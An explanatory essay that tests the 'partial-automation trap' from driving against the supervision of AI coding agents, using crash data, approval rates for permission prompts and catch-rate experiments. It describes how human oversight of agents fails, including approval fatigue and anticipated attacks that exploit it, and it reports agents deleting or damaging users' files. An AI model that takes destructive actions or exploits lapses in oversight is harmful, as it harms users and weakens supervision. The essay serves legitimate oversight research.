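# Whether the partial-automation trap transfers from vehicles to software agents

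## What is the partial-automation trap, and what would it mean for software agents to share it?

The partial-automation trap is the claim that a system is more dangerous than it looks if it works well enough for its supervisor to stop paying attention but not well enough to run without one. The usual example is a car that steers and brakes by itself while the driver watches the road. Because the car seldom makes a serious mistake, the driver has little reason to keep watching and gets little practice at taking over. When a mistake does happen, there is hardly any time to react. The idea predates such cars and comes from research on industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits.

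People now also supervise software agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act on computers, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. This looks similar to supervising a partly automated vehicle, since in both cases a person watches a capable machine, and some writers have concluded that the same trap applies. Whether it does depends on what the trap consists of.

### Levels of driving automation

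Engineers and regulators grade automated cars on a scale from 0 to 5. The current version is the standards body SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly and steps in whenever safety requires it. At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the car does all the driving under limited conditions, and the person must take over when the car issues a request. At Level 4, high driving automation, the car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions and never needs the person to take over.

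The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "you ride" in its *Levels of Automation*. A Level 2 driver is therefore still officially driving even when their hands and feet are idle. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes this as a paradox, since drivers must stay constantly attentive even though they have much less to do, and most of the driving automation on sale is Level 2.

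The standard's levels describe the role that a system's designers expect a person to play, whatever the person actually does. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The trap, if there is one, therefore lies in the gap between the expected role and the person's actual behaviour.

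### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer holds temperatures and flows steady while an operator sits in the control room in case something goes wrong.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the jobs nobody knew how to automate, which tend to be an arbitrary collection. The operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

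Taking over from automation requires skills that decay without use. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner and set the process oscillating. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing and is about to do, and this knowledge goes out of date even faster. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to build it up, but an operator who has to act suddenly has only minimal information. A takeover usually means that something is wrong with the plant, so it calls for more skill than usual.

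Watching the system is no easier. Citing vigilance studies by Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Plant managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The operator may also be unable to tell whether a given decision is right, because the computer was installed to consider more variables than a person can and decide faster. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

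The same paper limits the argument, and the limits are perhaps its most interesting part for software. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An operator has time to work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand if it can run on for several minutes without harm. The hard cases are failures that develop within seconds and processes that somebody has to stabilise because they can't be stopped, such as an aircraft in the air. She ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. A program on a laptop can be stopped at almost any moment, but stopping it does not recall an email it has already sent.

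In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Uwe Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's observations to AI agents nearly one by one. Agents are right most of the time, so the overseer's attention lapses. Experts who only oversee lose their expertise, and their successors never acquire it. Friedrichsen concludes that turning experts into monitors is unsustainable. The first part of the essay, which makes this argument, leaves out time pressure and whether a system can be shut down without much loss, and these were half of what made Bainbridge's control rooms dangerous.

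### Software agents and the people who supervise them

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents that researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The definitions have action in common. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that runs a command or fetches a web page. A tool call is a response from the model that triggers the tool to run. A permission prompt is a message that requires a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

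People supervise agents in three main ways. The first is approval before action, where the agent stops at a permission prompt. For example, if a developer asks an agent to tidy a project folder and it proposes a command that deletes an old directory, the command doesn't run until the developer reads it and presses "yes". Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, works this way in its Manual mode, with a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

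In live monitoring, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can interrupt. For example, someone lets an agent order groceries, watches it work in the browser, and stops it when the wrong delivery address appears.

A person reviewing afterwards inspects finished work, often before anyone merges or releases it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at the self-driving company Nuro that work overnight and return finished pull requests (proposed code changes) for people to review by morning.

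Claude Code sessions used to start in manual mode. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start by default in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the person and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Many users therefore no longer approve actions at a prompt. Their remaining oversight is to watch the session live, if they choose to, and to review the work afterwards.

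In practice, people mix these arrangements. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that 30.8% of survey respondents review changes step by step, while 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent before it acts, through configuration and planning, and describes their oversight as a set of ad hoc practices more than a single act.

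The arrangements are still worth distinguishing because they catch different problems. A reviewer who reads a pull request sees the changed code but may never learn that the agent also uploaded a file overnight. For reasons like this, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that teams treat code review and action approval as separate checks. The arrangements may also interfere with each other. The same study suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that developers who watch the output and interrupt when needed read approval requests less closely.

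*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers the best-developed vocabulary for this. It defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a failure it cannot resolve, a missing password, or a consequential action that needs approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

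Approval before action is roughly the approver's role in Feng and colleagues' scheme, but a person using Manual mode approves actions far more often than they had in mind. They consider an agent that must consult its user before each action to have low autonomy, however capable it is. Live monitoring is close to the observer's role, except that the observer can only switch the agent off, while a person monitoring it live can usually interrupt it, correct it and let it continue. The scheme has no separate role for review afterwards. A classification by Cihon and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), includes such review because it grades agents by whether they consult people at each step, on finishing, or not at all.

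The more useful idea in Feng and colleagues is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same agent can run under any of the three arrangements, so we can judge whether it is in the trap only for a given kind of supervision.

The comparison with cars is now common among programmers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation. In January 2026 Dan Shapiro published levels of AI-assisted programming and explained in *The Five Levels* that "the federal government had been there first – but for cars". Willison (2026) lists them from "spicy autocomplete" at level 0 to a "dark software factory" at level 5, a black box that turns specifications into software. At level 3, AI writes most of the code and the human becomes a full-time code reviewer.

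The level numbers do not carry over from cars to software, however. A Level 3 car does not need constant supervision from the person in it, while at Shapiro's level 3 the person does little except supervise. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) also pairs its levels with the SAE ones, but it gives GitHub Copilot as an example of Level 2, while Shapiro puts the original Copilot at level 0. The shared vocabulary suggests that people find the analogy natural, but that is not a reason to think it is correct.

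### The trap as an argument

With Bainbridge's limits put back in, the trap is an argument with four conditions:

1. Serious errors become rare, though they do not disappear.
2. As a result, the supervisor's attention and skill decline.
3. When an error comes, there is too little time to step in.
4. A missed error cannot be repaired.

The first two conditions describe how the supervisor gets worse, and the other two describe the circumstances that make this harmful. A drowsy supervisor with an hour to respond may recover in time, and one who misses an error may lose only an afternoon if the system can return to a checkpoint, a state saved before the error. People who apply the analogy elsewhere tend to include only the first two conditions, probably because the third and fourth seem too obvious to mention for a car at speed.

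The words "as a result" in the second condition also matter, because supervision can fail for other reasons. Mackworth's watchers grew inattentive because almost nothing happened, whereas a developer in Manual mode gets dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless. The dangerous action is rare in both cases, but boredom and overload are different mechanisms and might need different remedies. If developers approve carelessly because of a deadline, supervision has also failed, but making the agent less reliable would not fix it.

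### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who call supervised automation a trap may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that people supervising a reliable system catch far fewer of its serious errors than its design assumes. The strong claim, read strictly, is that supervised operation causes more harm than both doing the work by hand and running the system without a human supervisor.

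Some arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Expected harm per task is roughly

e × (1 − c) × h

where e is the rate of serious errors, c is the catch rate (the share of those errors that the supervisor stops before they take effect), and h is the average harm of an error that gets through. Take an invented agent that makes 2 serious errors in 1,000 tasks, with a design that assumes supervisors catch nine in ten. If they really catch one in ten, 1.8 errors per 1,000 tasks get through, nine times the 0.2 that the design promised. The weak claim is then plainly true. But if a person doing the same work by hand lets 5 errors through, the supervised agent is still the safer choice, assuming the errors are about equally harmful. If the person lets only 1 through, it is not. In both cases the inattentive supervisor is slightly better than none, since without one all 2 errors would get through.

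The formula also shows that fewer serious errors can get through after an agent improves, even if supervisors stop catching them. This contradicts the popular version of the trap, in which every improvement makes things worse. Suppose supervisors miss a fifth of an agent's serious errors, and a new version makes a tenth as many. Even if supervisors miss all of these, half as many get through as before. The new version would do more harm only if its remaining errors were worse, or if people gave it more work or riskier work. That could well happen, but it needs its own evidence.

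The comparison with an unsupervised agent is similar. A supervisor who catches anything at all reduces harm, other things being equal, so the strong claim can hold only if other things are not equal. Interventions might do damage themselves. Feng and colleagues allow that where information is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. The presence of a supervisor might also displace better protection. Feng and colleagues think fully autonomous agents may be justifiable in a closed environment, where actions cannot affect the outside world. If people run unsupervised agents in closed environments and supervised ones on their real files and accounts, the supervised agents could do more harm even if the supervisors do nothing wrong.

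Evidence for the weak claim has to be a catch rate, so someone must know where the serious errors were, either by planting them or by finding them later. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but an approval rate isn't enough, because a careful user might do the same if nearly all the commands are safe. We also need to know what catch rate the design assumes, and permission prompts come with no stated figure. At a minimum, a design that relies on the prompt as its main safeguard assumes people will refuse most of the dangerous actions.

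Testing the strong claim requires counting the harm under each arrangement on comparable work. For cars, that means comparing crash and insurance records for similar drivers on similar roads. For agents, it would mean comparing the same tasks done by hand, by a supervised agent and by an agent alone, and tracking the results long enough to find errors that give no visible sign when they happen. Ordinary usage data could easily mislead. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that people adjust their oversight to the risk and complexity of the task, so supervised sessions will probably contain more of the dangerous work.

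## How well established is the trap in vehicles?

The argument from cars to software agents can be no stronger than the evidence about cars. Crash and insurance records bear on the strong claim. Cabin cameras and investigations of individual crashes bear mostly on the weak one, because they show what drivers were doing when they should have been watching. The two kinds of evidence fit together less well than the popular version of the trap suggests, because drivers do stop watching but crash totals hardly change.

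### Crash and insurance records

The fullest crash studies come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), both funded by US insurers. IIHS (2024) summarised their work on Nissan and BMW cars, and its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", a convenience rather than a safety technology.

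The cars were 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, some with ProPILOT Assist, and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, some with Driving Assistant Plus. Both systems combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Cars with these systems also had features that act only in an emergency, such as automatic emergency braking, so the researchers had to find out whether partial automation prevented any crashes that the emergency features did not.

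HLDI looked at insurance claims first. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced claims further. For the BMWs, the reduction was 13% with warning and braking, and 25% when adaptive cruise control was added. Driving Assistant Plus brought no statistically significant further reduction. But claims data include many low-speed scrapes and don't record the type of road, so a real benefit on highways could have gone undetected.

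Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that benefit in police-reported crashes from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She calculated crash rates per mile driven for only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the kinds that partial automation might prevent. Her main analysis covered limited-access roads such as interstates, where drivers use these systems most. She left out BMW rear-end crashes because the BMWs with adaptive cruise control had better emergency braking too, which may also explain HLDI's 25% figure.

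In the raw data, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while emergency braking and collision warning alone accounted for a 49% reduction. The lane-departure crash rate was 34% lower (the IIHS summary gives 44%, but the paper's rate ratio is 0.66).

Cicchino then ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom switch on partial automation there, and the Rogue's lane centring works below 37 mph only when it has a car to follow. If the system had been preventing crashes, its advantage should have mostly disappeared on these roads.

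| Cars with partial automation, compared with cars that had only the emergency features | Limited-access roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan Rogue, lane-departure crashes | 25% lower | 31% lower |
| BMW, lane-departure crashes | 11% lower, not significant | no significant difference |

The Rogue's advantage was, if anything, larger where the system was mostly off, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains it. Headlights are one possible explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark. But better headlights cut single-vehicle night crashes by only about 15%, and they should matter less for rear-end crashes, where the other car's tail lights are visible. Cicchino also suggests that people who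 paid for the option may drive differently or drive more of their miles on highways.

The study found no added benefit from partial automation, but cars with it did not crash significantly more often in any of these comparisons. The study is a weak test for harm, however, because Cicchino knew only which cars had the system, not when drivers were using it. In a Volvo trial she cites, drivers had the system on for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. Suppose BMW owners used theirs for 15% of such miles, and it doubled their crash risk while on. The overall crash rate would then rise by 15%, assuming those miles were otherwise as risky as the rest. Her confidence interval for the BMWs runs from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more, so even that doubling would be consistent with her results. The systems were also early designs, and newer ones may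 do better or worse.

Carmakers' own figures do little to settle this. Tesla has published lower crash rates with its Autopilot system on than with it off, but Cicchino cites a reanalysis by Goodall that adjusted for the amount of freeway driving and found the two rates closer than Tesla had reported. In a June 2026 letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's safety statistics for its newer Full Self-Driving system misleading and incomplete. Even a company that wants to count its crashes may miss many. NHTSA explains in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes.

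### What drivers do while the car steers

The behavioural evidence is more direct. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 Boston-area drivers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them. The car had Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts coded when drivers used a phone, worked the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or did anything else that needed eyes and hands. The analysis covers about 139 hours on limited-access roads.

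Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers by software version. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on these activities.

| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
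| After both updates (9) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The 20 drivers who took part before the last update were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, the share of Pilot Assist time they spent on other things had more than tripled. This fits the trap's second condition, which predicts that people relax as they get used to a system that mostly works. The nine who drove after both updates were distracted about a third of the time from the start. The lane centring cut out less often by then, which may have encouraged them, but they also drove much more and had training that emphasised the system's benefits.

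The sample is small, however. The drivers between the updates used Pilot Assist for only about 0.6 hours in weeks 3 and 4, so one person's behavior could affect the result. Of the three differences between Pilot Assist and manual driving in those weeks, only theirs was statistically significant. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that signs of disengagement more than doubled after a month with Pilot Assist, but that result comes from an earlier analysis of some of the same drivers, those who took part before the updates.

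A separate study used a Tesla Model 3, which at the time checked attention only by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. In half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%.

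The drivers learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated. In the seconds around each alert, they looked away more, did other things more and had both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first. Judged only by the log of escalated warnings, they would have seemed to become more attentive.

Few studies measure how often drivers miss a car's errors, as opposed to how often they are distracted. The nearest thing to a catch rate comes from a test-track experiment described in the Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*. Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo Cars, had employees supervise a car that was heading for an object in the road. Alerts kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but almost 30% let the car hit the object. These drivers said afterwards that they had seen it coming and had trusted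 the car to deal with it until it was too late.

That implies a catch rate of a little over 70%, for a hazard in plain view and with the driver looking at it. It would be unwise to apply that rate to public roads, where drivers are more distracted but also have more to fear from a collision. The drivers' explanation matters more than the rate. Most accounts attribute the trap to boredom, but these drivers were watching and said they had left the decision to the machine. An alarm that sounds when drivers look away would not fix that problem.

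### What crash investigators found

NHTSA's largest investigation of supervised driving covered Tesla's Autopilot and closed in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use at the time or shortly before. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators excluded 489, for example because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. Another 145 cars left the road after losing grip, and 111 left it after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

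Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 in which it would have been visible for more than ten. Among 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

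The 82% figure covers only crashes, so it doesn't measure how often drivers miss hazards. It leaves out drivers who noticed in time and braked, and nobody knows how many of them there were. People driving by hand also run into things they should have seen. The data do show that when supervision failed, drivers often had seconds in which to react. NHTSA put much of the blame on the design, which combined a capable system with weak checks on attention. Tesla recalled the affected cars, about two million, to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that had worked.

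More recent cases show that watching the driver's eyes does not solve the problem by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two fatal crashes from 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera tracks their gaze.

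In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at almost 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane. The driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, and toward the end was looking mostly at the Ford's screen. In the last five seconds, the driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second. Those glances were too short for the driver to recognise a stationary car, but each one reset the timer for the next alert.

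In Philadelphia, the driver was facing forward and probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators recreated the position, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. In both crashes, a car just ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, although in Philadelphia that car's driver then lost control and hit a barrier.

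The NTSB cited overreliance on automation in both cases, as it had in all its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes. The Philadelphia case is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the driver was impaired by alcohol and going 27 mph over the limit, and might well have crashed without BlueCruise. Ford pointed out, in a CNN story carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures". That is consistent with the trap, because BlueCruise relies on the driver to spot what its sensors miss, and the San Antonio driver didn't do so.

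Federal regulators have since turned their attention to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets as well as highways and still requires a watchful driver. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars after reports that some had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report, counts 58 complaints and incident reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In March 2026 NHTSA moved a separate inquiry, into how the system handles poor visibility, to the stage that can lead to a recall. That inquiry covers more than three million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

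These inquiries are mainly about the system's mistakes. The supervising driver also failed to prevent each crash, but the counts don't show how often drivers intervened in time at red lights. Some drivers appear to have stopped supervising altogether. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports a September request for NHTSA to act on misuse of both Tesla systems. Early attributions can also be wrong. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a case in which the driver had taken control from the software.

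Some designs seem to keep drivers more involved. Certain systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others stay on and allow small corrections, which engineers call cooperative steering. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), a survey of 1,260 owners, people with cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would pass a badly positioned truck hands-free. Their answers may differ from what they do on the road. The NTSB cites separate research in which shared steering made lane keeping less precise but drivers more engaged, perhaps because they could feel that the car was imperfect. Several safety experts, including Ljung Aust, also favour keeping the driver active with the automation in the background. However, BlueCruise has both cooperative steering and a gaze camera, and neither Ford driver was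 steering before the crash.

### Supervised and driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis are the obvious comparison, since they carry passengers with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. In Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities (about 0.67 per million miles against 3.77). They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

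Independent researchers at IIHS found a similar result in a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Companies like Waymo have to report scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers excluded incidents too minor to compare. Among the remaining crashes, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

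The findings of 82% fewer crashes without a supervisor and no measurable improvement with one come from different kinds of comparison, so the gap between them doesn't show that the supervisor is the problem. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where people mostly use partial automation. Its benchmark is the average human driver, including drunk drivers and people in old cars without emergency braking, while Cicchino compared cars of the same model that already had emergency features. Every mile in Waymo's total was automated, whereas the Nissans and BMWs in Cicchino's study were probably driven manually most of the time.

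Most importantly, Waymo and BlueCruise cars differ in more than whether a driver supervises them, because Waymo's are built to handle every situation within their service area. Measuring the effect of supervision would require crash rates for the same system with and without a supervisor. The IIHS data come close to allowing this comparison. Of the 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to count, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under human supervision. But companies do not have to report their mileage, and Waymo volunteers it only for driverless trips, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for supervised operation. Even with that rate, the comparison could be skewed because the supervisors might have been covering newer software or harder routes.

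Level 3 cars would be another useful comparison, but IIHS describes them as "very rare", so they are unlikely to have much of a crash record.

### Which claim the evidence supports

The vehicle evidence supports the weak claim. A Level 2 system is designed to rely on the driver to catch whatever it misses. But drivers do other things while it steers, some learn to satisfy the attention checks without paying attention, and investigators keep finding crashes in which the hazard was visible for many seconds. The size of the shortfall on real roads is unknown, because the only figure that approximates a catch rate comes from a test track.

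The evidence does not establish the strong claim. Partial automation has produced no detectable rise in crashes compared with driving by hand, though the records are too coarse to rule out a rise while the system is on. Attention could fall without changing the crash totals for several reasons. The systems may seldom make a serious error on an easy highway, emergency braking may prevent some crashes that drivers fail to see coming, and drivers in the Volvo trial were distracted 10% to 19% of the time even when driving by hand.

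Comparing supervision with no supervision counts against the strong claim, at least when the car is the same. Neither Ford braked for the stopped vehicles in its lane, and a Level 2 car with nobody watching would presumably hit everything it failed to detect. Even a supervisor who misses three hazards in ten is much better than no supervisor.

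## Do people supervising agents stop paying attention, as drivers do?

Attention is easier to test with a software agent than with a car, because an experimenter can slip a dangerous command into an ordinary coding session and see who refuses it, but can't park a truck in front of an unsuspecting driver on a public road. Anthropic ran this kind of test on 1,053 people and published the results in August 2026. Those results are the closest thing there is to a measure of how often people catch a dangerous action when the agent needs their approval before acting.

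### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor. In an environment built for the study, they approved or refused an agent's actions at permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

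Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is what we would expect from the trap, but it accounts for few of the dangerous commands that testers missed. Testers who had barely started still approved about five in six. If everyone had caught dangerous commands at that early rate, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 14% to 17%. Testers may have approved these commands from the start because they were used to clicking "yes" in other software, didn't understand the command, or saw no reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs. Some of the decline may not be due to fatigue either, since the people who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous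 one appeared may simply have been those who clicked fastest.

Overload, rather than boredom, probably wore the testers down. The problem is usually called approval fatigue, in which people get used to a prompt and stop reading it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause it.

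The 13.6% may not carry over to real work, mainly because it comes from a test environment. Developers have more reason to read a prompt when their own files are at stake. But they also have deadlines, and the testers should have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figure when announcing that auto mode would become the default. Still, the figure would have to be far too low for the prompt to work as a main safeguard. Even if people caught dangerous commands four times as often in their own projects, they would miss nearly half of them.

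People can do much better when the prompts are easy to judge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were part of the job. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond it. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones and allowed 94% of the needed ones. Nearly all of them allowed one minor overreach, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the unwanted ones.

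Yan's participants met an action worth refusing every two or three prompts, while Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a whole session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, with details such as the recipient or the amount of money. Either difference could explain the gap. Results from another of Yan's groups hint that fewer prompts alone would not help much. In this group, a model let eight routine actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. They approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action. However, people spent only about two minutes per session making decisions, so nobody had time to get tired.

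A low catch rate does not always mean that supervisors have stopped paying attention, because shell commands can be hard to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research on the permission screens that apps show at installation, which few users read or understand. With agents, the prompt may also leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, so even an attentive user could have approved the command.

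### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak support for the experiment's finding, because when dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate is almost the same whether supervisors catch most of them or few. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A supervisor who refused 90% of the dangerous commands and approved everything else would have an approval rate of 99.91%. One who refused only 13.6% of them would have a rate of 99.99%. That difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to detect among refusals made for other reasons, such as wanting the job done another way. Real users refuse 3% of prompts, far more than either supervisor in this example, so if dangerous commands are anywhere near that rare, most refusals have nothing to do with danger.

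Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for smaller prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people approve the smaller prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan is also much more likely to need changing, because it is where the agent first shows how it has understood the request.

The contrast does show that users haven't stopped supervising altogether. They seem to concentrate on what the agent should do and leave it to work out how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports the same split in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. This is a sensible way to work, but an agent can still run a harmful command while following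 a good plan. For example, a user might reasonably agree that the agent should free up disk space, and the agent might then delete the wrong folder.

Many users have gone further and removed the prompts. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, so in practice they let the agent do almost anything without approval.

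Switching off the approval prompts is a decision, unlike a driver's drifting gaze, and it may be a good one for someone working on a disposable copy of a project. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful as they got used to an agent. They clicked through prompts they recognised, and sometimes skipped review entirely when a deadline was tight. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or haste as much as trust.

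It is unclear whether the prompts prevented much damage. Of the 290 damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 (28%) involved users who had let the agent act without asking. A similar share of Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. The two figures come from different sets of users and tools, so their similarity proves little, but if prompts prevented most accidents, users who had turned them off would probably account for more of the reports.

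### Is reliability the cause?

For the trap to hold, supervisors must lapse because the system has been working well, and not for some other reason.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what people do after an agent succeeds or fails. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a check that the participant could see, and in two it contained a silent error, which gave no visible sign and passed every check. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

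Whether participants caught a silent error seems to have depended partly on the previous task. They caught it in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. A single success may have been enough to undo the effect of the failure, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and some errors were much harder to find than others, with detection rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, though with numbers this small it could easily disappear in a repeat of the study. In an interview before the experiment, one regular AI user described a similar pattern: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

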